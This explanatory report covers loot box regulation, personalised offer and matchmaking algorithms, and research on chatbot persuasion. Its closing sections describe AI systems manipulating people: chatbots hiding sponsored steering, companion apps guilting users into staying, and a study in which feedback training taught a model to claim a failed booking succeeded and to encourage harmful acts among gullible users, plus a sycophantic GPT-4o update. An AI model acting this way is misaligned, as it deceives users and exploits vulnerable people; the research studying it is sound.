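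An age rating does not stop a child from making a purchase. Petryszyn notes in *Koniec z PEGI 3 dla gier z lootboxami. Europejski system zaostrza zasady* (2026) that PEGI ratings are only advice in Poland but have legal force in some other countries. Where they are only advice, their effect depends on whether parents check them and set up their children's devices to follow them. It also depends on companies declaring their loot boxes, because many online stores assign ratings through an automated questionnaire. In an earlier study that Xiao and Lund cite, 71% of popular games with loot boxes lacked the required warning label on Google's store.

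A rating of 16 may still influence companies more than a label does. A publisher that wants to sell a football game to 10-year-olds now has a commercial reason to remove the random packs. It is too early to know how many publishers will remove them, or whether younger children are spending less.

### Brazil's ban for children and teenagers

Brazil went further with Law 15.211/2025, a child protection law for digital services that came into force in March 2026. It bans paid loot boxes in games aimed at children and teenagers or likely to be played by them, using the age rating as a guide. Because the law names loot boxes, a company cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its prizes have no cash value.

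Brazil's penalties are much heavier than South Korea's. They range from a warning to a fine of up to 10% of the company group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (roughly $10 million) per violation. In serious cases, the company can lose the right to operate its service, temporarily or permanently.

Publishers can comply with Brazil's ban by removing loot boxes or limiting the game to adults. The ban can also affect paid items that aren't random themselves but are used to get a random result. In *Pokémon Go*, players find eggs for free and pay for incubators to hatch them, without knowing which creature will come out. By June 2026 the game no longer sold incubators in Brazil, according to Theriault.

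That is a real change to a very popular game, and it came within three months. An audit like the Belgian one could show whether smaller and foreign companies have done the same. There is no evidence yet on whether Brazilian children now spend less or have moved their spending to other items.

### Whether people can recognise a loot box

Labels, ratings and parental controls assume that adults can recognise loot boxes. Hall, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?*, tested this on 595 adults, most of them in the United States. Participants judged ten statements about loot boxes, then read a definition and looked at ten game screenshots and ten receipts, half of which involved loot boxes. They rated their certainty about each one on a six-point scale.

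The researchers scored how well people told the two kinds of screenshot apart, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A score of 0.72 means that, given one screenshot with a loot box and one without, a person would rate the one with the loot box higher about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Parents averaged 0.72 and other adults 0.77. People who never played video games averaged 0.68, compared with 0.77 for those who did. Parents and non-gamers were also worse at spotting loot box receipts, which may be the first sign a parent sees that a child has been spending.

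The difference between parents and other adults is small, and even people who play games made many mistakes. The parents may also have done better on the test than most parents would in practice, because about 85% of them played video games and everyone had just read a definition of a loot box. A parent looking at an unfamiliar receipt would not have just read one. Better labels would help parents more than extra settings that they have to know when to use.

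### Rules written around one feature

Enforcement seems to matter more than how strict a rule is. Belgium had the strictest rule, but hardly any of the top mobile games complied. In South Korea, where a regulator checked compliance, most games followed a modest rule. Rules about visible features are easy to check, since a researcher with a phone can test a game in an hour.

A broader definition of loot boxes closes loopholes but makes compliance harder to check. In his review of the Belgian audit, Karhulahti described *Wild Rift*, in which players can buy a season pass, play to earn a kind of energy, and spend it on loot boxes. It is debatable whether the company is selling loot boxes in that case. South Korea's law addresses some variations by also covering random upgrades to an item and random results from combining items. But Xiao and Park left both out of their study because they are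 often too complicated to understand in an hour of play.

Perfect compliance would show only that companies had removed loot boxes or labelled them correctly. Players might still spend the same money on limited-time offers or battle passes instead. The closest thing to a test of removal is still *Heroes of the Storm*, where spending among at-risk players fell after the game removed loot boxes.

Researchers could settle whether these rules worked by using purchase records that companies already hold. Xiao and Park argue that the law should require companies to share data, and that governments should bring in researchers before a rule takes effect so that they can measure spending before and after. Brazil's law and PEGI's new ratings are already in force, so researchers studying them will need companies' records from before they took effect.

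## How does software learn what makes each player pay or keep playing?

A company can earn a lot from loot boxes while charging everyone the same price and knowing little about each buyer, because of how people value a large collection of items. Software that learns about individual players can raise revenue further by choosing each player's offers, opponents or puzzle difficulty.

### What a fixed price can earn

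*Loot Box Pricing and Design*, by Chen, Elmachtoub and colleagues, models a company that sells a large catalogue of virtual items. Suppose a player values the items at amounts spread evenly from €0 to €1, with an average of €0.50, and the company doesn't know which items the player likes. If it sells each item separately at a price p, the player buys only the items worth more than p to them, which make up a share 1 − p of the catalogue. The company therefore earns an average of p(1 − p) per item in the catalogue, which is highest at a price of €0.50, where it equals €0.25.

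The player then buys half the catalogue. These items are worth €0.75 to the player on average and cost €0.50 each, so the player gains an average of €0.25 per purchase, or €0.125 per item in the catalogue. Economists call this gain the player's surplus.

The company can earn more by selling boxes that never contain a duplicate. The player can't tell which item will come next, so a box is worth about €0.50 to them, the average value of the items they still lack. If the price is just below that, the player keeps buying until they own almost everything, including items worth only €0.10 to them. As the catalogue grows, revenue approaches €0.50 per item, twice the revenue from separate sales, and the player's surplus shrinks to almost nothing.

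This works because even two players who disagree about every item will place much the same average value on hundreds of them, so one price can capture nearly all the value from both. In the researchers' simulations, boxes without duplicates earned more than 70% of the theoretical maximum once there were at least 100 items. A single bundle of the whole catalogue would earn slightly more, but many players couldn't afford it. With boxes, a player on any budget can buy one at a time until they can't afford another.

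Duplicates change the result because, as a player's collection grows, each new box is more likely to contain something they already own and is therefore worth less to them. After opening as many boxes as there are items, a player still lacks about 37% of the items (1/e, where e is about 2.718), so the next box is worth only about 37% as much as the first. The most profitable price is the one at which players stop buying at this point, which is about €0.18 in the example. The company then also earns about €0.18 per item, less than it would from separate sales.

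The player does better with duplicates than without them because the boxes are much cheaper. They end up with 63% of the items and a surplus of about €0.13 per item in the catalogue. If the company lets players trade in unwanted items, its revenue in this example rises by about 40%, to slightly more than it would earn by selling items separately. Chen and colleagues found that trade-ins can increase the players' surplus by at most 1.4%.

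Players in the model know the odds and get no thrill from opening a box, so the result shows that loot boxes can be very profitable without exploiting any weakness in players. Real buyers may value the opening itself, as the heavy spenders in Amano and Simonov's study seemed to.

*Designing Loot Boxes* uses a different model, in which loot boxes can make society as a whole better off because they let a company offer products at low prices to people who would never pay the usual price. But in the same model, a guarantee like the one in *Genshin Impact*, which promises players the item they want within a certain number of purchases, can raise the company's profit while leaving consumers worse off.

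A company that sells boxes without duplicates must track what each player owns, which is a simple use of personal data. It could also use this data to cheat. Chen and colleagues describe a company that announces equal odds for every item but secretly picks half of the items for each player and makes them 20% more likely than announced, and the other half 20% less likely. The player soon owns most of the likelier items and overestimates the chance of getting one of the others. In their model, this raises revenue by about 2%.

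The company picks a different half for each player, so the total number of each item it gives out looks fair. An auditor could detect the fraud only by checking individual players' records.

### Predicting who will spend, and why that is not enough

To treat players differently, many companies first predict each player's lifetime value, the total they expect to earn from that player. They train a model on data from past players' first few days, such as sessions played, levels passed and early purchases, to predict how much each player went on to spend. They can then apply the model to new players.

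It is difficult for software to learn what makes players pay because few of them do. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) examines a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. About 48% of new players came back the day after installing it, and 9% played on the 28th day. Among those who kept playing beyond the first 28 days, only about 4% had spent any money by then. A few very large purchases can also distort a comparison between two groups of players, so a company may need a huge sample to tell which version of a game earns more.

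Even a perfect prediction of spending would not tell a company whom to give a discount, because a player who is about to spend €100 may do so without one. Uplift models address this. Moraes, Proença and colleagues (2023), in *Uplift Modeling*, a tutorial from the travel site Booking.com, define them as methods for estimating what a treatment causes individuals or small groups to do. For a player with data x, the estimate is:

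uplift(x) = expected spending with the offer − expected spending without it

In a hypothetical example, a company could discount a €10 bundle to €7 for either of two players. The first has a 90% chance of buying at full price and a 95% chance at the discount, so expected spending falls from €9.00 to €6.65. The second has a 5% chance at full price and a 30% chance at the discount, so expected spending rises from €0.50 to €2.10. A model of lifetime value would rank the first player higher, but only the second is worth a discount.

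Companies cannot observe how the same player would behave both with and without an offer, so they give the offer to players at random and then compare people with similar data who did and did not get it. Games with large audiences have an advantage in personalisation partly because they can compare many small groups and still have enough people in each.

### Learning from every response

An uplift model usually learns from an experiment that has ended, while a contextual bandit keeps experimenting. Each time a player visits, the bandit uses their data to estimate how well each available offer would work, then picks one. It records what the player did and updates its estimates for similar players. It usually picks the offer with the highest estimate, but it must sometimes try others to learn how well they work.

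A bandit tries to get the largest immediate reward, which designers might define as the money a player spends on this visit. Reinforcement learning also takes account of later rewards. Its objective is usually to maximise the expected value of:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first period, r₂ the reward in the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much weight later rewards get.

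A pushy offer might bring in €10 from a player who then leaves, while a milder one might bring in €2 a week for ten weeks. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per week, the milder offer is worth about €13 and the system chooses it. If γ is 0.5, the milder offer is worth only about €4 and the system chooses the pushy one. The choice of γ can therefore determine how players are treated, even though the designers may see it as a technical setting.

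*BCRLSP* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes a reinforcement learning system for a shopping app owned by Alibaba, the Chinese retail company. Users who checked in each day could claim a small cash bonus to put towards a purchase within 24 hours, and the fourth bonus in a cycle was larger than the first three. The system chose the size of each bonus and received a reward of 1 if the user logged in the next day and 0 if not, so it was learning to bring people back, whether or not they bought anything.

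The team trained the system on records of past bonuses because letting an untested program experiment on customers could have been expensive. They also restricted it to bonuses that the old system had given reasonably often to similar users, since the records held little evidence about any others. A second program then divided the budget by comparing the long-term value of each possible bonus with its cost, and gave the larger bonuses to the users whose return depended most on them. In offline tests and live randomised tests, this approach kept more customers at a lower cost than the alternatives.

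More complex methods do not always earn more. In *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions*, the best single policy for all customers was to give nobody a coupon. Two simple bandits and one reinforcement learning program tied for first place, earning about 12% more than that policy. Another reinforcement learning program gave out the largest discounts and kept the most customers, but earned no more than sending coupons at random.

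The bandits also needed little data. Their revenue fell by only about 1% when they trained on 10,000 simulated customers instead of 100,000, so a company would not need millions of users to try them. The same paper lists Amazon, Booking.com, Wayfair and Stitch Fix as companies that have successfully used bandits or reinforcement learning to decide who gets what offer, when, and how.

### How a revenue objective can find vulnerable players

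A system using any of these methods could find people who have trouble controlling their spending without being instructed to look for them. Suppose that a game can show each player one of two offers. Offer A adds €0.20 in revenue per player, whoever sees it. Offer B adds €4 from one player in ten and nothing from the rest.

If the company has to show everyone the same offer, it should choose B, which earns €0.40 per player on average against €0.20 for A. A bandit can do better by learning who responds to which. It shows B to the tenth who respond to it and A to everyone else, and earns:

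(0.1 × €4) + (0.9 × €0.20) = €0.58 per player

That is 45% more than B alone. About 69% of the money, €0.40 of the €0.58, comes from one-tenth of the players.

The bandit identifies these players from any data that predict their response. The data might show that they play late at night, buy again within minutes of a disappointing box, or have spent heavily before. Some may be wealthy enthusiasts and others may have a gambling problem. The reward is €4 in either case, so it gives the software no basis for distinguishing between them. In real games too, revenue depends on a small group of heavy spenders, who are more likely than other players to have a gambling problem.

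Now suppose half of this group cannot afford what they spend, and the company could identify them and protect them by showing them offer A instead. Doing so would reduce revenue to €0.39 per player, a third less than before and slightly less than the company could earn by showing everyone offer B.

This example shows what could happen, and the size of the effect depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the people who respond most strongly to an offer are mainly those who enjoy it most, the same bandit algorithm would be harmless.

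### Choosing opponents who keep people playing

Software can also decide who plays against whom online, which is called matchmaking. Most systems pair players of similar skill, on the theory that people enjoy close matches. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked at EA, questioned that theory and proposed pairing players so that as few as possible would stop playing.

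In data from a popular EA game, the risk of quitting depended on a player's recent results. About 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row did not play again for at least a week. The figure was 3.7% after three wins and about 2.7% after two losses followed by a win.

On these figures, a fair match may not be the one that keeps the most people playing. If a player who has lost twice beats an opponent who has won twice, their risks of quitting are about 2.7% and 4.9% respectively, or 7.6% in total. If the opponent wins, the risks are 5.1% and 3.7%, or 8.8% in total. For a system designed to keep both playing, the better result is therefore a win for the player on the losing streak.

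The proposed system works in three steps. A skill rating predicts the chances of each result for every possible pair of waiting players. A second model predicts how likely each player is to quit after that result, based on their last ten matches and how often they have been playing. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk:

minimise the sum, over all pairs (i, j), of c(i, j) + c(j, i)

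Here c(i, j) is the chance that player i quits after being paired with player j. The two terms can differ a lot, but the system uses only their total. It could therefore give a player a match they will probably lose because they are likely to keep playing anyway.

The researchers tested this in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They created groups of 100 to 500 waiting players, paired them by different methods, and counted how many would play again within eight hours. In groups of 200 or more, the new method kept about 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill, or about two extra people in a group of 500. In groups of 100, matching by skill did slightly better.

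Chen and colleagues calculate that 0.7% per round would add up to 15% over 20 rounds, but this assumes the full gain repeats every round. A more basic problem is that the model that chose the pairs also determined which simulated players quit, so the test had to favour the new method if the algorithm worked at all. Real players might respond differently, especially if they noticed a pattern in their wins and losses.

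The paper also points out that a company could replace the risk of quitting with another objective, such as playing time or spending. In October 2017, Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, received a US patent on a similar idea, matchmaking that encourages purchases. In one of the patent's examples, the software matches a less experienced player with an expert who uses an item the newcomer might want to buy. After a purchase, the software can choose a match in which the new item works well.

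Activision said that it had not used the system in any game. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and companies often patent ideas that they never develop. Other game patents, including those on prices that change with a player's past behaviour, likewise show that a company considered a method worth protecting, but they do not show that players have ever encountered it.

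There is some evidence that this kind of matchmaking could work. Lundy and colleagues cite a 2022 study of online game data, in which Goetz and Lu found that players were more likely to buy virtual items after being matched with people who had them.

### Making the game easier to keep people in it

Software can change the difficulty of a single-player game, and a cynical designer might make puzzles harder so that players pay for help. But in the company experiment described in Ascarza, Netzer and Runge's study, players spent more when the game was easier, although the company had expected the opposite.

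Players of this game pass levels by matching pieces of the same colour. They can buy coins with real money and spend them on extra lives or on "extras" that make a puzzle easier. From level 40, they also reach a gate every 20 levels, where they must wait five days or pay the equivalent of about $1 to continue.

The experiment covered about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. The company randomly chose about 42% of them to get easier puzzles. The software made puzzles easier by placing more pieces of the same colour next to each other and supplying more special pieces that clear several at once. It updated the difficulty every night, and the less someone had played that week, the easier their puzzles became. People had written this rule in advance, so the system adapted to each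 player but did not learn from the results.

On the first day, the easier puzzles raised the share of rounds that players won from about 37% to 51%. Players completed about 6.8 rounds instead of 5.6, and the share who came back the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. After a month, those with easier puzzles had played about ten more rounds than the others, or roughly 20% more.

Players given the easier puzzles also spent more money. They were less likely to use extras in each round, as the company had feared, but they played more rounds, which gave them more chances to buy something. They were also more willing to pay at the gates, probably because people who have been making good progress do not want to stop for five days.

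Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the change earned the company an extra 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days, about four-fifths from purchases and the rest from advertisements. This amount is small for each player but adds up across millions of players. The estimate relies partly on industry averages because the company did not share its advertising revenue.

Easier puzzles raised revenue by more than twice the average amount among players who had already paid for something before level 20. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time played much more when it became easier, but this brought in little extra money. A system that learned to maximise playing time would therefore give easier puzzles to the stuck players, while one that maximised revenue would give them to past spenders.

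The experiment is strong evidence that difficulty affects how long people play and how much they spend. It measured only what players did, so it cannot show whether they enjoyed the extra rounds or were glad they bought more. It also studied only players who were losing interest in one puzzle game, and easier play might bore the most dedicated players.

In 2020, some players sued EA, alleging that it secretly adjusted difficulty in *FIFA* and other sports games to sell more packs. They dropped the case in 2021 after EA gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers. EA says its Ultimate Team modes do not adjust difficulty this way.

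### Experiments with prices and free gifts

Field experiments on price have had more mixed results. The trade site Game Developer reported that King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, let researchers vary its bulk discounts. Over three months, more than 14 million players saw discounts of 9% to over 70% on large purchases. These had almost no effect on short-term profit. Nearly all the change in purchases came from people who were already buying, and even huge discounts attracted very few new customers.

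The discounts in King's experiment had an average effect near zero, but infrequent buyers responded more to them than frequent buyers did. A company could use that difference to send discounts only to the people whose behaviour they change. The experiment did not test personalised discounts, so it does not show how much they would earn.

In another experiment in a free mobile game, Runge, Levav and Nair found that temporary price cuts were very profitable in both the short and longer run. Runge told Stanford's business school that selling one more virtual item costs a company nothing, so even a sale at a reduced price is all profit. Buyers can also use what they get immediately, whereas someone who buys five bags of crisps on offer cannot eat them all at once. The two experiments' results may differ because the other experiment varied the discount for buying in bulk, while this one ran promotions.

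Giving players free currency can also lead them to spend more. *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand* reports that players who received more free currency played more and also bought more currency, even though they had less need to buy it. The researchers could not tell which psychological or economic causes mattered most, but the result is similar to the one for easier puzzles, which also kept people playing and led them to spend more.

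### What games companies use

Companies have published more about personalised offers than about personalised odds or opponents. Mobile Dev Memo's 2023 article *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* explains that games mostly avoid charging people different prices for the same item, because players talk to each other and object when they find out. But personalised offers are among the most widely used tools for increasing revenue and engagement. A company can start with a simple version based on how recently each player bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend.

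The difference between a personal offer and a personal price can be very small. If a game offers one player 500 gems for €5 and another 800 gems for €5, the second player pays about 38% less per gem. Players may accept this more readily than different prices for the same bundle, because different bundles are harder to compare.

Mobile Dev Memo also describes a test that increased revenue per new user by 3% over several weeks, while less engaged communities of players became even less engaged. A company that looked only at average revenue would miss this decline and count the test as a success.

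The puzzle experiment is the clearest recent evidence of a games company adjusting the game itself for individual players. The company built such a system and tested it on a large scale, but the experiment doesn't show how common these systems are. The published work on matchmaking for engagement still relies on simulation.

### When adaptation helps players

Adapting a game to each player can make it better for them. Someone who has lost several matches in a row may welcome a win, and someone stuck on a puzzle for a week may want an easier one. A company that hopes to keep a player for years also has some reason to treat them well, and many designers believe that annoying players is bad business. Lundy and colleagues quote Eino Joas, then the lead designer of *Clash of Clans*, as saying that "retention always trumps monetization".

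Personal discounts can help too. In the earlier example with separate sales, the player bought only half of the catalogue, although each remaining item was worth something to them and would have cost the company nothing to supply. If the company cut the price of one of these items from €0.50 to €0.30 for this player, who values it at €0.40, both would gain.

But a company that knew enough to offer that discount could also charge €0.85 for an item worth €0.90. If it used personalised pricing, learned exactly what each item was worth to each player, and charged just below that, each player would buy the whole catalogue, the company would earn an average of almost €0.50 per item, and the player's surplus would be close to zero. Boxes without duplicates lead to the same result by hiding which item comes next.

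Players are sure to benefit only if the company uses what it knows to lower prices and never to raise them. If the price never rose above €0.50, the player in the example would keep the €0.125 surplus per item and might gain a little more from discounts on the rest. Even then, the company could set a higher standard price and then give most people a "discount" from it.

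## Can conversational AI persuade people to spend more or stay longer?

The game systems described so far mostly choose from options that designers created in advance, such as a discount or an easier puzzle. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to write its own replies. It can therefore write a new argument for each person and answer their objections.

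Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions, steer people towards a particular product, and keep them talking after they have said goodbye. There is much less evidence that chatbots make people spend more in total. Giving a chatbot information about the person in advance has usually added little to its effect.

### Changing people's minds

Most of the research is about politics. The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. In it, 76,977 UK adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about one of 707 political issues, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, agreement was 9.4 points higher afterwards than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

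Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's opinions roughly 41% more than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

A model's instructions clearly affected how persuasive it was. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

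Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for models with freely available weights, and made a small one at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily.

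The more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of making many claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions and were paid to prepare. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much they can write.

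The effect faded considerably. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In one experiment from the same project, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked with a chatbot gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was still detectable when participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

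Giving away part of a bonus is closer to spending than changing an answer about politics is, but it is still very different from buying something. The participants had only just received the money, and they could lose at most £1. Someone deciding whether to buy a €20 bundle of gems has to weigh it against other uses for their own money.

### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The odds of greater agreement after the debate were therefore 81% higher than with a human debater.

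*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4 without this information raised the odds by only 21%. That corresponds to being more persuasive than human debaters about 55% of the time, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. This version had only 150 debates per condition, so its estimates are imprecise. Even in the published version, the plausible increase in odds for the personalised chatbot ranges from 26% to 161%.

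The much larger *Science* study found a far smaller benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried putting people's initial opinions and their reasons for them into the model's instructions, and also tried two methods of training on personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, and never added more than one point.

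Studies outside politics also have mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, so a company that misjudges a customer may persuade them less than it would with a generic message. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a 2025 study found that AI-written adverts did as well as human-written ones when they targeted people's personalities, and better when they used general principles of persuasion.

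Tailoring may still be useful despite these results. A chatbot with no prior information about someone still reads and responds to what they write, so the experiments measure only what extra data adds to an already personal conversation. The experiments also fix in advance what the chatbot argues for, whereas a shop can use personal data to decide what to offer, to whom and at what price, which is how the retail and game systems made their gains.

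### Steering a choice of product

An early experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* by Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), had people talk with a shopping assistant that had hidden instructions to favour one of two products, then make a hypothetical choice between them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% of participants did not notice the steering.

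In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic test with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or cheaper than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

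The researchers also asked people which books, if any, the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed nothing counts as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
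| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference on its own. Instructing the chatbot to persuade led to a large increase in sponsored choices, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

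The chatbots often promoted the sponsored books by making the others sound worse, either adding warnings about them or describing them briefly and flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more. The chatbots rarely made false claims, so a rule against them in advertisements would have prohibited little of this.

The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help somewhat, since the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points, but even with that reduction about half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

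### Whether steering makes people spend more

Salvi and colleagues also let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The chatbots changed which book people chose but did not make them value it more.

The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, since the people they persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else. But the average book cost $7.40 and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, so most cannot have been very attached to their choice. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book.

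Nobody in this experiment paid with their own money, so it cannot show whether a chatbot leads people to overspend. Steering could still raise spending if the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. Those tests measured the models' recommendations, not travellers' purchases. Together, the results suggest how a chatbot could increase spending, but an experiment with real purchases would need to confirm it.

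Users can sometimes avoid sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to the prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, doing so cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten models with freely available weights, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people are unlikely to do this unless they already suspect the advice is biased.

Companies may have a reason to make advertisements in chatbot answers hard to notice. *LLMAdBench* describes a study in which 179 people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers that did not disclose them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites evidence that disclosing such advertisements lowers trust and makes them seem more intrusive.

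### When a companion app answers a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of support. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so the companies that run them have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave.

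The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some replies told the user they were leaving too soon, and others suggested that the companion would be hurt. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, put this pressure on the user.

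Many people leave without saying goodbye, which limits how often an app can use this tactic. In the three sets of human conversations studied, about 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a neutral reply, and for 98 seconds if the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Four other kinds of pressure, including guilt and a description of the companion grabbing the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

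According to the paper's summary, these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. That is close to the rise in the average number of messages people sent, from 0.23 to 3.60. People stayed about six times as long.

People seemed to stay for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as they might have with a human.

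An extra minute or so matters little by itself. The participants were also paid volunteers talking with a new companion, not people who had used one for months. The effect was the same after five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond. The study did not measure whether people used a companion more over the following weeks.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion said it needed the user, and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. It was 43 after the companion promised one more thing, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply.

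The tactic that kept people longest therefore did not make them want to leave the app. Software that learned from both time spent and cancellations would probably stop using guilt but continue to promise one more thing. People's complaints would be a poor measure of how much it influenced them.

### How training on approval can teach manipulation

A chatbot can manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how this can begin during training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. They often train a second model to predict those judgements, then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. This makes the model produce more of the replies that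 people like.

But people's ratings mostly reflect what they like at the time. If users rate flattery above an unwelcome truth, training on these ratings will produce more flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can also reward false replies if users cannot tell that they are false.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), shows this in a simulation. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from other language models playing users.

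In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

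The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included background about the user, which suggested that the 2% were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

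Being a small minority did not protect these users, because the model could recognise them. It could get approval from both groups by telling them apart, much as the software in the earlier example gained revenue by showing players different offers.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect than lying.

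When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the replies, but the result suggests that looking for a stated intention to manipulate would miss many cases.

The users in this study were simulated, and their feedback was deliberately designed to reward harm. Training had similar effects on other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any commercial chatbot manipulates people this way.

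A milder version of the problem affected real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, as one would expect if the problem was that it pleased people too much.

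*Who's in Charge?* explains that developers now also train models on examples based on written principles, but that human feedback is still central. Developers can reward other results too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rewarded changes of opinion and produced a more persuasive chatbot. A company could use the same method to reward purchases or longer conversations.

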